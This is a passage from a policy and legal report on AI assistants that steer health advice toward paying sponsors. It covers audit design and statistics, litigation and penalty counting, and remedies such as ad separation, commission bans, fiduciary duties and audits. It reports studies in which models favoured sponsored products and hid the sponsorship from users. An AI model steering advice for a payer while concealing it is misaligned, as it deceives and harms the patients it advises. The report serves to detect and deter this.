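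Neither shows what the assistant would have recommended without the sponsor. For that, the investigator needs a matched test, which puts the same questions to the same model with and without the sponsor's instruction or advertisement:

1. Write the questions and the rules for classifying answers before collecting any answers.
2. Assign each run at random to the version with the sponsor or the version without it.
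3. Start a new conversation for every question.
4. Remove anything that reveals which version produced an answer, and have two people classify the answers independently.
5. Report every result, including those that help the provider.

The classification rules must define what counts as a recommendation. An answer that lists the clinic third, with a warning, shouldn't count the same as one that tells the patient to book. Blinding the people who classify the answers also takes some work, because an answer that mentions the sponsor reveals which version of the model produced it.

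If software classifies the answers, people should check a sample. In one early run by Maier and colleagues, the classifying model reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when the original study implied about 65%. In another, the classifier detected the word "sponsoring" in a model's private reasoning and wrongly classified the model as having disclosed the sponsorship to the user, so apparent concealment fell to 3%, against roughly 96% in the original. The provider's expert will look for errors like these, so an investigator should keep every answer and every classification, as Maier and colleagues did.

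Only the provider can remove the instruction, so a proper matched test needs the provider's cooperation or a court order. The next best evidence is a comparison of logs from before and after the contract took effect. Suppose the clinic's injection rises from 10% of recommendations to 25%, while a similar treatment with no sponsor rises from 10% to 13%. Whatever caused the 3-point rise probably affected the injection too, so about 12 of the injection's 15 points would be attributable to the contract.

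### How many answers an audit needs

In the drug-advertisement study, models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. An investigator who expects an effect of that size can calculate how many answers to collect:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of answers in each arm of the test, p₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 0.476. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if the sponsor has no effect. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

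n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.0159 ≈ 236

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 239, so about 240 answers in each arm is a sensible target. If the model then recommended the drug in 84 of 240 answers without the sponsor and 114 of 240 with it, the increase would be 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. That is good evidence of an effect but a rough measure of its size. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 930 answers in each arm. Even a well-planned audit has a one-in-five chance of missing the effect it was designed to detect, so a provider can't treat one negative result as proof that the sponsor had no effect. The 5% significance level is a scientific convention, whereas a civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not.

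The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to one clinical case are not. In the drug study, the advertisement sometimes changed a model's choice for one patient from never to always. Asking about that patient 240 times would produce 240 near-copies and say almost nothing about other patients. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by the design effect:

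design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how alike answers to the same case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 24 cases, ten answers to each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 240 answers give about as much information as 65 independent ones. Collecting more answers per case can't raise that number above 80. To get the equivalent of 240 independent answers, the investigator would need about 89 cases, asked ten times each.

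Using the same cases in both arms recovers much of the loss because differences between patients cancel out. But a sponsor may sway the model strongly in one case and not at all in another, so it takes more cases to tell how typical the effect is.

### Updates, memory and wording

A model update can ruin the comparison if one arm runs before it and the other after. The original flight study implied a sponsored rate of about 71% for GPT-4o, and Maier and colleagues later measured 45%. If an update caused that drop, as they suspect, it moved the result twice as much as the drug advertisements did. Investigators should alternate between the two arms on the same days, record the model version and repeat a fixed set of questions to detect changes. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a test of its successor is weaker evidence, so investigators should use the demand to obtain a working copy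 of the earlier model.

PPC Land (2026) reports Florida's allegation that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information from past conversations, was on by default. With memory on, the clinic's name might carry over from one test run into a run on the same account that is supposed to have no sponsor, which would make the sponsor's effect look smaller. Testers can avoid this by using fresh accounts with memory turned off.

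Real patients often leave memory on, however, and what an assistant knows about them can strongly affect what it recommends. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users with privileged backgrounds and 27% of users with disadvantaged backgrounds. A second test should therefore give the accounts in both arms identical, realistic histories. Both arms must also use the same wording, because Pouryousef and colleagues found that tools returned nearly the same advertisements when a question was repeated but substantially different ones when the researchers changed the user's intent, for example by adding a wish to buy.

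### What users understood, and whether it mattered

A test can show that payment changed the advice, but a deception case also depends on what users took the advice to mean. To measure that, researchers can survey two groups, showing one group real answers from the logs and a control group the same answers with a clear disclosure of the payment. Suppose 45% of the first group and 20% of the second think that nobody paid for the recommendation. The 25-point difference is a fair estimate of the share of people misled by the lack of disclosure. That would probably be enough, because in a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertising, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn an FTC finding of deception if an advertisement misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

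The people surveyed should read whole conversations, because the net impression can build up over many turns. An assistant might say early on that the evidence for stem-cell injections is thin, discuss the patient's fear of surgery for several messages, and then urge her to book. The provider would quote the early warning, but the patient may remember the advice to book. When the misleading part comes first, a later correction may not help the provider. The FTC's 1983 statement says that a seller can break the law by using deception to secure the first contact, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. In a 2022 order against a group of moving companies, published by the Florida Attorney General, a Florida judge similarly reasoned that the injury occurs when the misrepresentation is made, and that the misrepresentation taints the decisions that follow.

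Materiality is easy to prove for a false claim about health or price, but a provider may dispute it for a hidden commission, and courts don't always let a state skip proving it. Hawaii won $834 million from Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi for failing to warn that their blood thinner Plavix worked poorly in some patients. According to Justia's *Hawaii Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the state's highest court reversed the finding of deception because the trial judge had treated materiality as settled before the trial. An investigator should therefore ask in the survey whether people would have chosen differently if they had known about the $50 a month.

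### When a doctor stands between the advice and the purchase

A patient who wants compensation, unlike an authority, usually has to prove that she followed the advice. The provider may answer that a doctor examined her and made the decision.

Ethicon argued similarly that its brochures couldn't deceive patients because doctors must explain the risks of surgery. The California Court of Appeal rejected the argument because Ethicon had misled the doctors too. That reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant that misleads only the patient, if she then sees a well-informed, independent doctor. In the unproven-treatment case, though, the doctor works for the clinic that sells the injection. In the costlier-equivalent case, a clinician may confirm that the drug suits the patient without considering whether she could get the same result for $15, so the clinician's approval doesn't explain why she overpaid.

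Proving that the payment affected a particular patient is harder. On the audit's figures, if 1,000 patients ask, the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug to 476 of them, and 350 of those would have heard the same recommendation without any payment. The payment accounts for the other 126, or about 26% of the recommendations. A patient who has to prove that the payment probably changed her own answer would lose on these numbers, even though the audit proves that it changed many people's. Courts in toxic-exposure cases have often looked for a doubling of risk for the same reason.

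She has two ways around this. Her expert could rerun her own conversation with and without the sponsor, which may give a much clearer result than the average. Or she could base her claim on the undisclosed payment and testify that she would have compared prices if she had known about it.

Insurers are better placed to prove their losses because they pay for many patients at once. The health plan Kaiser sued Pfizer over fraudulent marketing of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for conditions it didn't help. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Boston accepted a statistical analysis of how the marketing had changed prescribing, without requiring evidence about each doctor, and upheld a judgment of $142 million. An insurer that reimbursed thousands of unnecessary subscriptions could try to prove its loss the same way.

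### Obstacles to class actions

Few patients would sue alone over $2,820, but a class action lets one patient sue on behalf of all of them. A federal court allows a class seeking damages only if the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. A provider would stress that every user typed something different and got a different answer. The strongest class would probably be people who bought the subscription after a recommendation that did not disclose the payment, because the same fact was missing from every conversation.

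Sampling can sometimes support such a class. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers use a sample to estimate unrecorded working time because each could have relied on the sample in a separate suit. A member suing alone couldn't rely on an average that proves only a 26% chance of causation. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), every member also needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court, so users who read the recommendation but bought nothing would get none. Because state laws on reliance differ, the lawyers may have to bring separate classes for different states.

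The provider's terms of use may prevent a class action. Companies commonly require customers to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration, and courts generally enforce such terms. But the terms don't bind an attorney general, who never agreed to them.

### What the FTC can still recover

The FTC used to be able to seek refunds directly in federal court. It did so against Scott Tucker, whose payday lending business had misled borrowers, and won $1.27 billion. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award because the agency had relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises only injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) notes that this section had been the FTC's main way of obtaining money for first-time violations.

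The FTC can still get a court to stop a hidden commission. For money, it has slower or narrower options:

- *Refunds after an administrative case.* Under section 19, the agency must first win a final order in its own proceeding, which it has to start within three years of the conduct. It then has to convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A secret instruction to favour a sponsor might meet that test, but an honest error wouldn't.
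- *Refunds or penalties for breaking a specific rule.* The agency can go directly to court, but it has no rule on paid advice from AI assistants.
- *Penalties for ignoring an earlier decision.* A company can owe more than $50,000 per violation if it knew that the FTC had already condemned the practice in a contested case. Settlements such as LendEDU's don't count. In 2023 the FTC sent about 670 sellers of health products notices about unsupported claims, so an investigator should check whether the clinic or the telehealth company received one.
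- *A joint case with a state.* This is how the FTC and Georgia obtained refunds for the stem-cell patients.

State law can allow generous refunds. The Florida judge in the moving case allowed full refunds even to customers who had received something of value, and did not let the companies deduct their costs. The state only had to estimate the companies' gains approximately, and the companies then had to prove the estimate wrong. In the unproven-treatment case, the same approach would clearly allow recovery of the provider's $500. Recovering all of the patient's $5,000 would probably require suing the clinic as well.

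### How courts count violations

At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per wilful violation, 1,000 offending conversations could mean $10 million. But no court has decided what one violation is when an assistant gives the advice. Suppose the 1,000 conversations involve 400 users, of whom 50 bought the treatment, and the assistant repeated its recommendation in 2,500 messages:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Florida maximum |
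|---|---|---|
| The instruction to favour the sponsor | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each user who paid | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each user who received the recommendation | 400 | $4 million |
| Each conversation | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Each message | 2,500 | $25 million |

The judge in the Florida moving case held that a court may impose a penalty for each consumer who paid. That supports the second row but doesn't rule out the others. The maximum penalty rises to $15,000 when the conduct affects older people, as it may well do in a case about arthritis.

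Which conversations break the law also depends on the legal theory. If the violation is failing to disclose the payment, every paid recommendation counts. If the violation is changing the advice for money, the drug study's percentages suggest that only about 26% of paid recommendations count, and nobody could identify which ones. For 1,000 paid recommendations, that would reduce the maximum from $10 million to about $2.6 million.

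Other states have counted in different ways:

- *Communications.* The California Court of Appeal upheld $1,250 for each deceptive leaflet, web page or other written item, $302 million in all. It distinguished an older case in which judges had refused to count every copy of a newspaper, because Ethicon had aimed its material at doctors and likely patients. An assistant's personal answer is more closely targeted still.
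- *Prescriptions.* In the Plavix case, the first trial judge counted 834,012 prescriptions at $1,000 each, according to the Hawaii First Circuit Court. A second trial produced a total of $916 million, as Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers, Sanofi Liability in Hawaii Plavix Case Grows to $916 Million* (2024) reported, and the companies settled for $700 million in 2025.
- *People affected.* The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Quartz explains that this was 37,500 for each of two provisions, based on the jurors' estimate of how many teenagers Meta had affected. The state had wanted to count 208,000 users for each.

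A state may not need an exact count of violations. Ethicon complained that California's accountant had extrapolated from one salesperson's orders to the whole sales force, but the company couldn't say how many brochures it had distributed and offered no better method. A provider that deleted its logs could likewise have no figures of its own to dispute a state's estimate.

Judges also have wide discretion over the amount. Regulatory Oversight describes a New Jersey car dealer that owed $10.19 million for 511 violations in October 2025. The same court cut the penalty to $793,500 after the dealer pointed out that it had had no chance to respond to the state's request for the maximum. The dealer then argued that no customer had complained and that it couldn't afford to pay, and the court cut the penalty to $155,800. A large AI company would struggle to argue that it couldn't pay, but in Florida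 it could reduce its risk of a penalty by repaying users early, because the Florida Statutes' *Civil penalty* (2023) section lets a court waive the penalty for a company that has already made full restitution. Otherwise the penalty goes to the state treasury, and users have to recover their money separately.

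## Rules and product designs that would close the gaps

Suing a provider can bring penalties and sometimes refunds, but usually long after the patient has paid. Other remedies are meant to prevent the bad recommendation, or at least make it easier to detect. The table shows what five of them would do in the test cases if the provider complied fully.

| Remedy | Unproven-treatment case | Costlier-equivalent case | Unpaid-error case |
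|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ad selection from answers | Helps only if the clinic's money enters through the ad system | Helps only if the telehealth company's money does | No effect |
| Ban commissions in health conversations | Removes the $500 motive | Removes the $50 motive | No effect |
| Duty of loyalty | Forbids recommending the injection for the provider's gain | Probably requires mentioning the generic | No effect without a duty of care |
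| Show the fee and cheaper equivalents | Reveals the $500 | Reveals the $50 and the $15 generic | Little effect |
| Keep logs and allow audits | Makes steering provable | Makes steering provable | Could expose a repeated error |

### Keeping advertising out of the answer

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects an advertisement:

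1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for matching ads.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check relevance, policy, targeting and budgets, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price.
5. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply unless it is inappropriate or arrives too late.

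The model that writes the answer runs on separate services and code from the ad system, so a failure in the ad system doesn't delay the reply. But OpenAI's own model writes the introduction in the last step. If the introduction made a claim about a treatment, OpenAI would struggle to argue under section 230 that the claim was the advertiser's.

Platforms can keep ads separate from the model's advice even when the ads appear inside the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model first writes a complete answer without ads. The platform then inserts ready-made, marked ads between passages without changing any of the answer's sentences. Because an ad usually stays the same for weeks, the platform can check its claims before anyone sees them, which it can't do with claims that a model writes on the spot.

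Advertisers in this design never see the conversation. They bid on broad subjects, called genres, and the platform estimates what each slot in the answer is worth to them:

value of a slot = sum over genres of (advertiser's value for the genre × probability that the slot fits the genre)

Suppose a hospital group values an ad at $4 beside text about joint care and $1 beside text about general health. A passage with a 70% chance of being about joint care and a 30% chance of being about general health is worth $3.10 to the group. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 slots, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. Winning users' acceptance may be harder than running the auction quickly. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, 64.6% called ads in chatbots' responses unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

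Keeping ads separate from the assistant's answers seems affordable. OpenAI's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to EconoTimes. The main cost is forgone income, since the book experiment suggests that a model that argues for a sponsor sells far more than an ad placed beside neutral text.

#### What separation doesn't stop

Separation keeps advertisers' data out of what the model reads while it writes, but it doesn't affect how the developer chooses the model. A company that chooses between versions by how much advertising revenue they bring in may still end up with one that favours advertisers' treatments. To prevent this, the company has to keep advertising revenue out of the measures it uses to train, compare and release models.

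Payments can also influence an assistant's advice through rankings, without any ad. If a partner's directory favors clinics that pay, an assistant that looks up clinics there may favor them too.

Some features also let users cross the boundary between answers and ads themselves. Snyder found that a menu on ChatGPT's ads lets users ask ChatGPT about the ad. The ad's content then presumably enters the model's input, which is how the advertisements in the drug study changed the models' choices. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by a business. If a clinic could sponsor one, a patient could go from an answer kept separate from ads to the clinic's sales agent without leaving ChatGPT. The separation is also voluntary, and OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* promises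 to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

#### How an outsider could check

OpenAI lets people on the free plan opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could put the same health questions to free accounts with and without ads. If the answers favour advertisers only on the accounts with ads, advertising is influencing the answers. But if both kinds of account use the same model, this test can't detect a bias the model learned in training.

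Researchers can also monitor what leaves the user's browser. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) sent a sensitive prompt to 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and fifteen shared conversation addresses or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use a website. This method can disprove a privacy promise, but it can't show what happens on the company's own servers. Snyder wants the separation to be "verifiable", which would require letting an auditor inspect those systems and the criteria for releasing models.

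### Banning commissions or advertising in health conversations

A ban on commissions would be enough to remove the payment from both paid test cases, since neither involves a visible advertisement. A ban on all health advertising would also stop a hospital from buying a labelled ad for its cardiology department, and it would be harder to defend under the First Amendment because it would suppress truthful commercial speech. A ban on commissions resembles existing laws on paid referrals.

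A ban would probably cost little today for a provider that has never taken commissions. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so $1 billion a year in advertising is a little over a dollar per user, and health ads bring in only part of that. But one $500 commission would equal a year's advertising revenue from about 450 users, so a provider might be tempted to start taking them.

Britain tried something similar with human advisers when it banned commissions on retail investment advice from the end of 2012. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. Some advisers also stopped serving people with small savings, who couldn't or wouldn't pay a fee instead. Answering one more question costs far less with an assistant than with a human adviser, so a ban is less likely to leave patients without advice.

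A badly drafted ban would be easy to evade. The clinic could replace the commission with a flat "technology fee" and renegotiate it each year according to bookings. It could also pay by click. OpenAI already offers campaigns optimised for conversions, such as purchases, but billed by click, so a ban on payment per sale wouldn't cover them. A provider could use a conversation about a painful knee to show the clinic's ad the next day beside a question about train times. The ban would need to cover any payment that depends on which treatment people choose, and any use of health information to target ads in later conversations.

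### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first because that person depends on their expertise. Doctors and lawyers are examples. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that assistants should meet the same standard when their makers design them to behave like human advisers. The companies would bear the duty, not the software. It would have three parts:

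- *Best interests.* The assistant acts in good faith for the user and doesn't prolong conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing. Honest mistakes are not breaches.
- *Conflicts.* The company discloses any conflict of interest, removes it or has the assistant decline to answer. For example, an assistant giving advice on small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders fund the platform.
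- *Privacy.* The company doesn't share, sell or exploit what users say in ways that harm them.

A duty of loyalty would help most when an assistant recommends the costlier of two equivalent options, where every statement is true but the advice doesn't put the patient's interests first. It would do little when the assistant makes an error with no payment involved, because a wrong answer given in good faith isn't disloyal. The patient would need a separate duty of care for that.

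Some evidence suggests that such duties work on human advisers. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, in US states with and without a fiduciary duty on brokers. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But courts have had a long time to work out what a broker owes a client, and nobody has tested a comparable duty on an AI assistant.

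The most serious objection to the duty is that it is vague. Erickson would require disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised, and accepts that the meaning of "best interest" varies between cultures. A provider's engineers couldn't turn that into a specification, because it doesn't settle whether the assistant should recommend the cheapest treatment, the most convenient or the one with the fewest side effects. An assistant that applied the duty too strictly might also refuse lawful requests. Erickson answers that it should advise and warn people, but leave the decision to them.

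Providers would also object to the cost and argue that advertising pays for free access. OpenAI says that ads fund its free and low-cost plans. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have said the same about their duties, and that AI companies have ample money. This is only a partial answer, since lawyers and doctors usually charge for their advice. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related problem in a 2019 critique of an earlier proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may want revenue that comes at users' expense.

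A provider could accept the duty and then ask users to waive it in the terms of use, because fiduciaries may generally act on a conflict if the client consents. A law would have to rule out such consent. It could also start with a narrower duty that bars payments from influencing advice about treatment. That would settle both paid test cases without requiring anyone to define a patient's best interests.

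### Showing the fee and the cheaper equivalent

Disclosing the fee is the cheapest remedy, but research on human advisers suggests that it can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was higher. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average, compared with about $20 without disclosure. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not by enough, and earned less than people who received no disclosure.

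Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but were more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or when the disclosure came from someone else.

Real patients may hardly react when they learn about companies' payments to their doctors. Susannah Rose and colleagues ran a randomised trial at a US medical centre, published in 2021, in which some patients received letters about these payments before their appointments. These patients knew more about the payments, but they didn't trust their doctors less or miss more appointments.

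In a study by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, life insurance agents in India evaded a rule that made them disclose their commission on one type of policy. They switched to recommending other policies that paid high commissions and needed no disclosure.

Some of these problems may be smaller with software. Patients have less reason to worry about offending a chatbot than a human adviser, though a chatbot with a warm personality could bring some of that worry back. A model doesn't feel entitled to push harder because it has disclosed a commission, but the employees who write its instructions might. Disclosure may help most by discouraging providers from taking on conflicts of interest in the first place. In a later study, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. A provider that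 had to print "We earn $50 a month if you subscribe" might decide not to take the money.

Showing patients the $15 generic gives them information they can act on. In the flight experiments by Maier and colleagues, asking for a neutral comparison and the cheapest acceptable option almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. A rule could require assistants to give a comparison by default, so patients wouldn't need to suspect anything first.

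Somebody would have to decide what counts as equivalent. The FDA's Orange Book lists generics that pharmacists can substitute for a brand-name drug, so a rule could start there. But the Orange Book doesn't compare different drugs, or a telehealth subscription with a visit to a local doctor. A provider could evade the rule by promoting treatments that have no listed equivalent or by burying the generic in a long table. The unproven injection has no equivalent either, and "No cheaper equivalent found" might make it look exceptional. For such treatments, a statement about the evidence would be more useful than a price comparison.

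### Keeping records and letting outsiders audit them

The other four remedies depend on logs and audits, even though these forbid nothing themselves. If nobody could check its records, a provider could hide a commission with little risk of being caught. Logs and audits are also the only remedy that could help much in the unpaid-error case. An auditor who found that an assistant regularly sent people to stem-cell clinics could tell the provider, which could then no longer claim ignorance if it did nothing.

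The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because stored health conversations are a target for hackers and litigants. Erickson suggests letting users choose conversations that disappear. A provider could limit the risk by keeping contracts, system prompts and model versions for years but only a random sample of conversations, with names removed.

The provider should keep a much larger share of conversations about any treatment that someone pays it to promote, because a uniform sample could contain too few of them to audit. If 300 million people each have one health conversation a week, a provider handles about 15.6 billion a year, and keeping one in 100,000 leaves 156,000. If one health conversation in 10,000 concerns injections for arthritis, the sample will contain only about 16 of those.

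Audit laws can also fail because companies decide the laws don't apply to them. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, but employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. In a 2024 paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. A law on AI assistants should apply to every provider above a certain size whose assistant answers health questions, and should let a regulator choose the auditor.

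### Bills and official proposals in 2026

State legislators have introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The tracker has columns for advertising restrictions and independent audits, so both ideas are part of the debate. But many bills have other aims. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, would limit what chatbots may say to children and how companies collect data, but the tracker doesn't list it as restricting advertising.

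Congress has focused on children and data. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, which wouldn't protect adults who ask for health advice. Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reported the same month on a proposal to ban selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The ban might not cover a provider that uses the data itself to choose a clinic's ad, since that isn't necessarily a sale. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

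Two official proposals, the FTC's statement on undisclosed objectives and the EU's Digital Fairness Act, come closer to addressing paid steering. The FTC statement was not yet final at the end of August, and the EU act still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments.

### A checklist before taking a health advertiser's money

The lawyer completes the first four items, the engineer the next five, and both sign the last.

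1. List every payment, including payments through intermediaries, and what triggers each one. Refuse any that depends on the treatment's price or on how many patients buy it.
2. Check the laws on kickbacks, patient referrals and medical advertising wherever the campaign will run. Record whether Medicare or another public programme could pay for anything the advertiser sells.
3. Obtain the evidence for every health claim in the ad, and for any introduction that a model will add. Have someone qualified read it.
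4. Compare the deal with every public promise about advertising, including old announcements, and correct outdated ones before the campaign starts.
5. Map every route by which the advertiser's material could reach an answer: the system prompt, search results, outside tools, memory and users' questions about the ad. Close each route or label what comes through it.
6. Confirm that nobody uses advertising revenue to train, compare or release models.
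7. Test health questions with and without the advertiser, and repeat the test after every model update.
8. Ask the assistant in several different ways whether anyone pays for its recommendations, and check that its answers are true.
9. Set up the records: contracts, prompts, model versions and a large enough sample of conversations about the advertised treatment.
10. Name the person who can stop the campaign, and write down in advance which test result would oblige them to do it.
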